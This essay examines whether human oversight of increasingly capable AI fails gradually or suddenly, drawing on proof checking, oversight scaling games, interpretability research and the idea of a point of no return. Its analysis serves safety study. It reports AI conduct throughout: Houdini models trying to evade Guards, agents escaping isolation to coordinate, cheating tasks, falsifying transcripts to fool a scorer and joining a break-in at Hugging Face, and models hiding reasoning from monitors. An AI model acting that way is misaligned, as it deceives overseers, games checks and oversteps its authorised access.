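A supervisor can oversee a system more capable than itself if checking the work is easier than doing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some effort, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 is easy. The same is true of proofs. Suppose a proof has twenty steps, and ten moves look possible at each. A mathematician might have to search through 10²⁰ sequences of moves to find the proof, but a checker only has to confirm that each of its twenty steps obeys the rules. A twenty-first step would make the search ten times as long but add only one step to the check.

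Lean, a proof assistant program, checks proofs written in its own formal language. Checking a proof this way takes no mathematical talent, so people can use Lean to check work that none of them could have produced. By early November 2026, a committee of five outside physicists was examining an AI-generated proof from OpenAI that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The committee withheld the proof from the public during its review. According to Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, it prioritized the Lean version over 1,147 pages of other material.

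Later that month OpenAI published a preprint, with a formal version for Lean, whose main theorem puts the exponent of matrix multiplication at exactly 9/4. This means that multiplying two very large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 operations, where many researchers had expected a figure close to n². Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes a 111-page argument with a long, indirect section on networks and geometry. But the file that states what Lean must check is short and readable. It lists the operations a program may use, counts each as one unit and requires the answer to be exact. Anyone who understands that file and trusts Lean can accept the theorem without following the 111 pages.

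Human understanding came later. OpenAI published the faster method, which supplies the upper half of the result, on 2 October. Within four weeks, Shpilka (2026) had offered colleagues an explanation in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. By the end of November, Rafael Pass had found an independent proof of the upper half, and other mathematicians had extended that half to more number systems. Wiener's delay did no harm here because a theorem does nothing while people catch up, whereas a system that runs a power grid keeps acting.

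### What a proof checker leaves open

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a particular statement, but people have to check that the statement is the one they wanted. Suppose a customer orders a program to sort lists and specifies only that its output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a computer could prove it. The customer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

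The Yang–Mills committee faced a subtler version of this problem. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) described in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* how they were comparing the definitions in the Lean proof with those standard in physics and mathematics. Three weeks later, Douglas and colleagues wrote that a computer settles whether such a proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal statement OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee devised stronger tests, which the submission passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, an omission that a proof checker would not detect.

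Oversight succeeded here across a wide gap. The Lean proof greatly reduced how much the committee had to judge for itself, but the task still took experts, because people who didn't know what Yang–Mills theory should look like might have accepted the weaker statement.

The matrix result has a similar, smaller mismatch. The manuscript's theorem covers programs that use division, but the formal version does not. Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that, over infinite number systems, removing division doesn't change the exponent, so the omission hardly affects the main result. But the Lean check does not cover the manuscript's exact minimum of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. Manuscripts with no formal version are riskier. In October, OpenAI withdrew three of them, all in algebraic geometry, after a sign error was found.

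A proof also establishes only that a theorem is true, so a model that has proved a thousand theorems may still behave badly in another job. Nobody knows how to express a claim like "this policy will be good for the country" in a formal language such as Lean.

### Research that a computer can't mark

Some work can be scored even when it can't be proved correct. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), 20 AI models designed experiments to solve eight open-ended problems in AI research, and a separate AI ran them. The results were compared with the best human attempt at each problem. The leading model, Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of their cost. People could see that the AI had outperformed the experts because the experiments produced measurable results.

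TasteVal also shows how the choice of measure can make progress look sudden. The leading models' performance, measured by computing efficiency, has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, but their final scores show no break in the trend.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests models on a task without a score of this kind, deciding which of two AI-written proposals for AI safety research is better. For each research question, four experienced researchers rated proposals on a five-point scale, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons in which the researchers felt strongly confident and the ratings differed by at least two points. On the remaining 92 pairs, the best model, Fable 5, agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing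 and an estimated 77 per cent for other human researchers.

With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points each way, so even the best model was hard to distinguish from random guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, yet both scored near chance on these pairs. This suggests that a model can improve greatly at most kinds of work without becoming a better judge of research.

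This is limited evidence, because the labels are opinions and a model that disagrees with them could occasionally be right. Fable 5 did better, at 69 per cent, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it. In a comment on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, a reader also objected that the researchers seemed to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the model did very little thinking and could not search the web.

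Before the discussions, the researchers' estimated agreement was only 53 per cent. Even on the clearest cases it was 77 per cent, so two competent people would disagree on nearly a quarter of them. If oversight of this kind of work got slightly worse, the change would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement. Oversight might fail without crossing a visible threshold, because it was never very reliable.

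In other work, people can still see where AI falls short. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees. The supervisors there are still more capable than the systems they supervise, at least at those tasks.

### How oversight changes with the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure the decline in oversight. They had language models play games in which a Guard supervises and a Houdini tries to defeat the supervision. They used the results to give each model two ratings on the Elo scale used in chess, one as a Guard and one as a Houdini. When the two players' ratings are equal, the Guard has an even chance of winning. By the usual chess formula, its chance falls to 24 per cent if it is rated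 200 points lower than the Houdini, and to 9 per cent if it is rated 400 points lower. They measured general ability with a separate Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" predicts that a model's rating at a game depends on its general ability in three stages. Below some minimum level, the model can't really play, so its rating stays flat. Above that level, the rating rises in a straight line until the model plays as well as the game allows, and then it goes flat again. The paper reports this pattern in a game where two players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who brings the total to 1, 6, 11 or 16 can always win from there, so a model that has learned this strategy can't improve any further.

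The upper flat stage helps explain why proofs are easy to supervise. Lean already checks proofs perfectly, so a more capable prover gains no advantage over it. Oversight is most at risk where the supervisor's rating has nearly stopped rising while the rating of the system it supervises is still going up.

Engels and colleagues also studied what happens when AI systems supervise each other in a chain. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes trusted if this succeeds and then oversees the next. Every step has to work. Suppose that a Guard would have a 200-point advantage over an equally able Houdini, that both ratings rise by one point for each point of general ability, and that the last system is 500 points more able than the first Guard. Their formula then gives:

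| Steps in the chain | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | 61% | 14% |

Shorter steps are safer, but the chain needs more of them. Two steps work best in this example, but the chain still fails more than four times out of five.

For the four games meant to resemble real oversight, they estimated how often a chain would succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability:

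| Game | The Guard's task | How ratings change with general ability | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify a secret killer among them | Both rise, the Guards' faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge hears two AI debaters and picks the right answer | The judge's rises, the debaters' stays flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor spots a fault that another model has hidden in a program | Both rise, the Houdini's faster | 10.0% |
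| Wargames | A monitor stops a fictional AI from escaping its company | The monitor's rises, the AI's stays mostly flat | 9.4% |

Even the best of these is far below what engineers expect in other fields. American regulators, for example, require nuclear reactors to have core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

The differences between the games support the view that the decline depends on the task, but the individual figures are shaky. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis barely won half their games against the weakest Guards, so the estimate of 10 per cent seems to rest on extending the fitted lines to systems stronger than any tested. The more able Houdinis won more often because more of their programs worked, and they were no better at hiding faults. In Wargames, an AI narrator decided whether the fictional AI had escaped, which is very different from testing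 whether a real one could.

These results also cannot show on their own that oversight fails gradually, because the Elo formula always produces a smooth curve. A smooth curve can still be steep. For a Guard's chance of winning to drop from 90 to 10 per cent, its opponent has to gain about 760 points on it in the game. That requires a gain of 760 points in general ability if each of those points is worth one point in the game, but only 95 if each is worth eight, and 95 points might separate one model from its successor. A company that tested only finished models would then see oversight work well with one and fail with the next, even though the curve has no break.

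### Weak teachers and strong pupils

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied whether a weak supervisor could train a stronger model, which they called weak-to-strong generalisation. They trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. Suppose the small model gets 60 per cent of answers right and the large one would get 90 per cent if trained on correct labels. If the large model gets 75 per cent when trained on the flawed labels, it has recovered half of the gap between them.

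The large models regularly did better than their teachers. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2, from 2019. It recovered much less when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer. The experiment showed that imperfect supervision could bring out abilities a model already had, though how much depended on the task. It didn't show that people could judge the answers, because the researchers already knew the correct ones.

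These models are long out of date, and some later research turned to debate. Engels and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, one by Zachary Kenton and colleagues and the other by Akbir Khan and colleagues, which found that a judge can become more accurate by interacting with a stronger AI. Greater ability in the AI made oversight easier, which is the reverse of what the horizon metaphor would suggest. This result depends on the debaters really opposing each other, so that each has a reason to expose the other's errors. In the games that Engels and colleagues ran, a better judge clearly helped on three sets of questions but made little difference on a fourth.

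### How to look for a sharp drop

Researchers could test for sudden failure by having the same supervisor oversee a series of systems, each slightly more capable than the last. The tasks would need answers that the experimenters know and the supervisor doesn't. The supervisor's success rate should fall a little with each system if oversight fails by degrees, but hold steady and then collapse between two neighbouring systems if it fails suddenly.

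Engels and colleagues ran 50 wargames for each pair of models, which leaves a margin of error of about 14 percentage points each way when the true rate is near 50 per cent. They would need at least 200 games with each of the two systems to distinguish a ten-point drop from chance.

Repeating the test with different supervisors would help explain any sudden collapse in oversight. If oversight always collapsed at the same capability gap between supervisor and system, the gap would be the likely cause. If it collapsed with the same system regardless of the supervisor, that system had probably gained a new ability, as some language models suddenly learn to add. Researchers could also allow more time for each decision. If the success rate recovered, the supervisor had been too slow, as Wiener feared, and people could restore oversight by slowing the system down. If it didn't, they would need a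 better supervisor or other evidence, such as from examining the model's internal workings.

Human oversight as a whole can decline gradually even if it fails suddenly on each task. Suppose people supervise a hundred tasks and abruptly lose the ability to supervise each one, but at a different level of AI capability. The number of tasks they can still supervise would then decline smoothly as AI improves. Conversely, if control depends on many separate checks all working, a small decline in each check can cause a large decline in control. If twenty independent checks each work 99 per cent of the time, all of them work together 82 per cent of the time. If each works 90 per cent of the time, all twenty work together only 12 per cent of the time.

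How people arrange their checks affects how suddenly oversight fails. If any one of three independent checks is enough to catch a fault, and each works 90 per cent of the time, all three miss it only once in a thousand cases. If each works 50 per cent of the time, all three miss it once in eight. But three AI supervisors trained on the same data may make the same mistakes, so the second and third may add little.

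Researchers cannot test oversight on systems more capable than any that exist, but they can widen the gap in capability between supervisors and systems by using weaker supervisors, as Burns and colleagues did. If oversight of a particular task declined smoothly across a gap much wider than the one people will face next year, that would be some evidence against oversight of that task failing suddenly before then. It would be weaker evidence about a system with abilities that none of the tested systems had.

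## Do AI systems become impossible to understand?

Vinge's wall and goldfish, and the more common image of AI as a "black box", all suggest that people will become unable to understand how AI systems reason as those systems surpass them. In engineering, a black box is a device whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they can't.

Understanding an AI system can mean at least four things: predicting what it will do, explaining why it made one decision, knowing what goals it pursues, and following the concepts it uses. A person can do one of these without the others. Anyone with an identical copy of a chess program can predict its every move by running the copy, without understanding any of the moves. A spectator may be able to explain one sacrifice, because it forces checkmate, but not understand the rest of the game. People can know that the program's goal is to win even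 when its plans baffle them. A student can learn a concept from a master's games but still fail to guess the master's next move.

The metaphors suggest that people would lose all four together. Knowing a system's goals probably matters most for keeping control. If people could be sure that a system would accept correction, they could tolerate being unable to follow its mathematics.

### A box that people can open

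No signal escapes a black hole, but anyone with a copy of a neural network can inspect all of it. The network is made of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron adds up numbers from earlier layers, weighted by the network's parameters, and passes on a result called its activation. The company that runs the network can record every parameter and activation, repeat the same calculation, or change a single number to see what happens. Neuroscientists can do very little of this with a living brain.

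Having access to a model's parameters doesn't amount to understanding the model. Reading 100 billion parameters at one per second would take more than 3,000 years. No engineer chose these numbers. Training adjusts them automatically until the model performs well. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), the researcher Martin Wattenberg compares this to growing a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed without knowing how it works.

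Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, separates two claims that the black box metaphor combines: that nobody can look inside a model, and that nobody has finished understanding what is there. Customers who use a model over the internet can't look inside, because they see only text. For anyone who has the parameters, only the second claim is true. Biologists are in a similar position with the worm *C. elegans*. They have had a complete wiring diagram of its 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what it does.

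### From neurons to features and circuits

Researchers began by looking for neurons that each stood for one idea. They found some in models that recognise pictures, such as a neuron that responded to cars and drew on others that responded to wheels. But in language models, most neurons respond to many unrelated words and ideas. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, attributes this to what researchers call superposition. A model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts.

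To untangle a network's activations, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild them from a long list of patterns, using only a few at a time. Many of these patterns, called features, have a recognisable meaning, such as hesitation or music that expresses discontent. Researchers can also strengthen or weaken a feature. When Anthropic amplified the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, its model Claude brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is better evidence than a plausible label because it shows that the feature affects what the model does.

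Researchers then trace how features act on each other in groups called circuits. When someone asks Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to activate "Austin". The model therefore identifies the state before answering and doesn't simply associate Dallas with Austin. The research also found that the model uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages, according to Willison's (2025) summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*.

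These are real explanations of single decisions, but they cover only part of what a model does. Anthropic found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so the researchers had probably found at most about 3 per cent. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the 2025 paper that traced the Dallas example, reports that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

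### What four grandmasters learned from a machine

The goldfish comparison implies that even if researchers find every feature in a superhuman system, some features might stand for ideas that people can't grasp. Hanson replied that people, unlike goldfish, can think abstractly and so can learn new concepts. Researchers have since tested this claim with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself.

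McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts appear in AlphaZero's network during training, although it had never seen a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have. There was some reason to expect such concepts, because activations in one late layer of the network varied in 8,269 independent directions across AlphaZero's own games, but in only 7,857 across games by human grandmasters.

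To find a concept, Schut and colleagues used the fact that AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before it moves. They took the continuation it preferred and a worse one that it had considered. If z⁺ stands for the network's activations at some step along the preferred line and z⁻ for those at the same step along the worse line, they looked for a list of numbers, v, such that

v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

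at every step, with as few numbers in v as possible different from zero. Such a v picks out something that the preferred plan has more of. They also searched for things a plan avoids, by reversing the inequality. Nobody had to tell the method what to look for, so it wasn't limited to concepts with human names.

Some candidates were already familiar, and others applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two stages. They first used positions that illustrated each concept to teach an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, then tested it on new positions. This eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder because they could reconstruct those concepts about as well or better from human games, which left fewer than 18 in every 1,000 of the original candidates.

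Then they taught 13 of the concepts to four grandmasters, all of whom hold or have held a world title. An earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to solve a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The grandmasters received no verbal explanation and were never told which puzzles shared a concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

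| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king, so White could give up the queen a few moves later for a lasting advantage. Without that advance, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on this concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

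Schut and colleagues fairly call their study a proof of concept, since it had no control group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may only have learned to expect strange moves. They still missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves. But the study counts against the strongest form of the goldfish comparison, because no amount of teaching would help a goldfish.

It's harder to say how far the result applies beyond chess. Chess has fixed rules and a known goal, and a stronger player can show why a move works by playing out the consequences. AlphaZero's training also gave it no reward for hiding anything. The players who studied its concepts were among the best alive and could draw on centuries of chess theory, whereas people who oversee AI may lack such expertise in a science the AI has just invented. The filters also kept only concepts that another program could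 learn from examples. The study therefore shows that people can learn some of a superhuman system's concepts, but not what share.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper layers that account for its better play. They call these deeper representations "alien". People may still be able to learn representations that don't match existing human concepts. Schut and colleagues found their teachable concepts in late layers of AlphaZero, where a search for familiar ideas might have found little.

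### What researchers can read in the models of 2026

The leading language models write out reasoning in plain language before they answer. This reasoning is much easier to read than activations, but it may not describe the real computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

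As models improve, their written reasoning may reveal less. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Training can make this worse. An OpenAI study cited by Henry found that penalising a model for bad thoughts in its written reasoning teaches it to hide them. These findings are the best evidence that AI reasoning is becoming harder to observe, but they concern only one way of observing it, which has so far lost only part of its usefulness.

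The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows the value and the weakness of written reasoning. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, describes how METR and the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, where they relied on about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. OpenAI has said that the monitoring it uses on its released models would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but that monitoring wasn't running. However, the agents had researched how to falsify their transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, and couldn't rule out having missed better ones.

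Neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions any attempt to read the model's activations, and METR had no access to the main model involved. Henry concludes that the model looked unreadable "because it went unread", but the limits of interpretability techniques are also part of the explanation. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as long chains of reasoning by agents in complicated environments. The investigators might have learned little from the activations even if they had been able to record them.

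Newer tools turn activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. A closer reconstruction means that the description contains more information about the activations. When Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, it revealed cases where the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. Ordinary testing could easily miss this, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere.

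The training, however, rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful description, so a sentence could mislead a human reader and still contain what the second copy needs. Dubach notes in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that the descriptions can include false claims and vary with the layer the researchers examine. In some examples, researchers edited a description and the model's output changed accordingly, which suggests that those descriptions captured something the model was using. Dubach still recommends checking repeated themes by other methods before treating them as findings, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did for their main cases.

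In July 2026, Anthropic also published a method called the J-lens, which reads a small part of Claude's computation that the company compares to a mental workspace. The workspace can hold thoughts that never appear in the model's output. *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* (Bergmann, 2026) explains that Anthropic claims only an analogy with one theory of conscious thought, though many readers took it to mean that Claude is conscious. *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes how other researchers test whether models can report on themselves by inserting a "thought" directly into a model's activations. Because the researchers know what they inserted, they can check the model's report against it, which they can't do with an ordinary thought.

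These tools can recover some of a model's unspoken beliefs and intermediate steps, but none gives a complete account of a leading model or a dependable list of its goals. Anthropic's interpretability team, which used to aim mainly to understand fully the mechanisms inside neural networks, has changed its priorities accordingly. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words. The team evidently doesn't expect full understanding soon enough to rely on it, though this doesn't mean it is impossible.

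### Is understanding losing a race?

Amodei argued in 2025 that interpretability was in a race with the intelligence of AI models. He was willing to bet that within five to ten years it could become an "MRI for AI", a scan that reliably finds problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power. But he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. On those estimates, people would have such systems for three to nine years before they could reliably examine them. He considered it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they worked.

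He proposed more research, laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and limits on chip exports to China. He hoped the export limits would give democratic countries a lead of a year or two, part of which they could spend on interpretability. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

Researchers could lose this race without reaching a limit on what they can understand, if models grow more complex faster than understanding improves. Suppose researchers have identified 3 per cent of a model's features. If the number they can identify doubles every year while the number in the newest model triples, after five years they will know 32 times as many features, but only 0.4 per cent of those in the newest model. Amodei says the race isn't "all-or-nothing", because each advance makes it easier to find problems.

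If interpretability works like a medical scan, it doesn't have to keep up with everything a model can do, since a doctor can find a tumour without understanding the whole body. If dishonesty left a similar trace in every model, researchers could look for that trace and ignore the rest. Nobody has shown that it does, and a trace that is reliable in one model might be missing from the next.

More capable AI could also speed up interpretability. Researchers already use AI to label features, and natural language autoencoders are themselves language models. Capabilities and interpretability might then both advance faster, but people would have to trust the AI that did the interpreting. They can test it on facts they planted in a model, but its reports are harder to verify when nobody already knows the answer.

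The other possible reply is that nobody has to race. If interpretability needs more time, slowing AI development would help as much as speeding up the research. Amodei wrote that "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it", but he runs one of the companies driving AI development. Whoever slows down alone may fall behind, which is why Amodei's plan relies on having a lead.

### The argument that full understanding is impossible

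The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks more time wouldn't be enough to fully understand advanced AI. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he makes two claims about it. Unexplainability means that some of its decisions have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility means that, for some decisions, no human can completely understand any completely accurate explanation.

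One argument is that any explanation short enough to understand must leave something out. Suppose a bank's network uses 100 facts about each applicant to decide on loans. An explanation that mentions the two most important facts leaves out 98 others that affected the decision. A complete explanation would be a copy of the network, which explains nothing. Yampolskiy supports this argument with a theorem that no data compression method can shorten every string of N binary digits without losing information, because there are 2^N such strings but only 2^N − 1 shorter ones.

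The theorem is correct, but it only shows that some strings can't be compressed. A network that has learned regularities isn't a random string, and much of what it does may have a short description. An explanation can also be incomplete and still answer the question exactly. Physicists explain the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules. The bank might tell an applicant that the network would have approved her loan if her income had been £3,000 higher. The applicant can understand this, and the bank can check it by running the network again.

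Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which implies that some true statements about whole numbers have no proof within a given formal system. If decisions correspond to statements and explanations to proofs, some decisions have no explanation. Yampolskiy admits that this translation into mathematics need not preserve what the decisions mean. Also, any decision a computer has actually made came from a finite calculation, which someone could in principle repeat step by step, even though Gödel's theorem might prevent a proof that the decision was the best one.

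Yampolskiy's argument from the limits of the human mind is stronger. People can hold about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine might hold a trillion. Nobody has had a measured IQ above 250, so he expects people to be unable to understand any concept that requires a higher one. Teamwork and extra time can partly make up for these limits, as Hanson and Sullivan argued in 1998, but people who had to decide quickly would have to accept a simplified explanation, like the one a five-year-old gets about where babies come from. A deceptive AI could also tailor a convincing lie to each listener.

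Yampolskiy concludes that a non-trivial explanation "can't be both accurate and understandable", but one of his own examples suggests otherwise. A chess program could explain why it sacrificed its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. This explanation is completely accurate and a good player can follow it, though it only covers why the move was right, not how the program came to choose it. In chess, that may be all anyone needs. If a system might be pursuing a hidden goal, people would also need to know how it chose its action, because it could do the right thing for a bad reason.

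Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that people can't control advanced AI, partly because they can't understand it. It quotes the researcher Bill Hibbard, who fears that people won't be able to sort out the effects of conflicts between an AI's interests and their own. But this inability doesn't follow from a lack of complete understanding. People have never completely understood another person's mind, yet they often know enough to decide whom to trust and what safeguards to keep. Yampolskiy also accepts that systems range from fully explainable, such as a program that plays noughts and crosses, to fully unexplainable, which would mean that understanding declines by degrees.

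### How to tell a wall from patchy understanding

The test for a sudden failure of oversight would also work here. Researchers would plant hidden faults in increasingly capable models, and teams would look for them. Amodei describes one such exercise, in which one team gave a model a fault such as a tendency to exploit loopholes. Several of the teams that looked for the fault found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. On a similar test, AI agents with natural language autoencoders did better than agents without them.

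If the teams began to fail at about the same level of capability for every kind of fault, and neither extra time nor new tools helped, that would suggest that models become impossible to understand beyond that level. If understanding is patchy instead, the teams would keep finding some kinds of fault in the strongest models and missing others, and new tools would help them find some of the faults they had missed. So far, understanding looks patchy. Researchers can detect an unspoken belief in one model but couldn't explain how another handled most of the prompts they tried. Models' written reasoning is becoming less informative, while methods for reading their activations are improving.

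The chess study suggests a way to test whether an AI system's concepts become impossible for people to learn as it grows stronger. Researchers could extract new concepts from successively stronger versions of AlphaZero and teach them to grandmasters, while a control group studied equally hard puzzles on unrelated ideas. It would be the first good evidence for the goldfish comparison if the grandmasters learned fewer of the concepts from each stronger version, and eventually none, while other programs could still learn them all.

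A planted fault may be easier to find than one that develops during training, so success on these tests could make people overconfident. Developers could also make the tools unreliable by training models against them. Dubach warns that if developers reward a model for activations that the tools decode as harmless, it may learn to produce activations that satisfy whoever reads them. The model could then pass an inspection without becoming safer.

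## Could anyone recognise the point of no return?

Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) that, for people hoping to prevent an AI takeover, the date it happens matters less than an earlier one, which he called the point of no return. This is the day they lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly. He was writing partly for people planning careers, who need to know whether a project that takes ten years to produce results would finish too late to help.

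Kokotajlo gave three examples of a point of no return. In the first, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to give it the right goals, and rivals will build their own before anyone can persuade them not to. In the second, fairly weak AI systems are spreading through the economy, safety research has fallen behind, and so many people are profiting that politicians can't slow things down. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made public debate so tribal that no government will take the danger seriously. In all three cases, no AI has seized power and people could still physically switch the machines off, but they can no longer agree to do it.

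The point of no return is hard to date because it depends on a forecast of how people will behave. Someone who decided in 2025 that commercial pressure had made any slowdown politically impossible would have been surprised by September 2026. By then Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown, as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

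It also depends on whose ability counts. Kokotajlo wrote of "we AI risk reducers", a small community that might lose its influence while parliaments and armies kept theirs. He also conceded that this influence might fade over several years, or might already have begun to. In that case there would be no last day to recognise, although each year of delay would still leave the community with less influence.

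### A deadline that people can move

People could pass the point of no return on an uneventful day, while every instrument gave a normal reading, just as a traveller could cross a black hole's horizon without noticing. But people can shift the point of no return by preparing for it, whereas physics fixes the horizon's location regardless of what the traveller does.

Suppose that, if nobody did anything more, people would lose control of AI at some date T. Suppose also that they need a time R to respond, which includes noticing the problem, agreeing on a remedy and carrying it out. The last day on which they could usefully begin is then

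T − R.

If T is three years away and a government would need two and a half years to pass a law, build a way to shut systems down and train people to do without them, it has to start within six months. If the law were already in force, the shutdown worked and the staff were trained, the government might need only a month, so its deadline for starting would be 29 months later, even though the AI is the same.

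The gradual loss of human skills and influence could also bring a point of no return closer, even if AI does not improve. A power company whose engineers can still run the grid by hand could switch off its AI this afternoon. If it lets those engineers go and would need two years to train new ones, the last day on which it could act in time comes two years earlier.

Nobody can measure T, but an organisation can measure much of R by holding drills, as hospitals and airlines do. People can also act while uncertain about T. If T is equally likely to fall at any time between two and four years from now, and a response takes 18 months, people who begin within six months will certainly be in time. Those who begin 18 months from now have an even chance, and those who wait two and a half years have none. People who delayed would see no sign during that period that it had become too late.

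### What happened in July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face gives some idea of how quickly people would recognise a loss of control. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how it began. On 8 July OpenAI started testing whether AI agents could turn known software flaws into working attacks. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in complete isolation. Some were given tasks that turned out to be impossible, and while looking for a way to cheat they discovered they could leave messages for each other in a shared software store.

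About 1,200 agents used this message board over the following days, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had found a way to produce the right answer to any task in the test. They wrongly believed that the automated scorer would read the records of their work and reject answers obtained this way, so they set out to deceive it. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others volunteered for experiments that might make them fail their own tasks. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most commonly to learn how the scorer worked.

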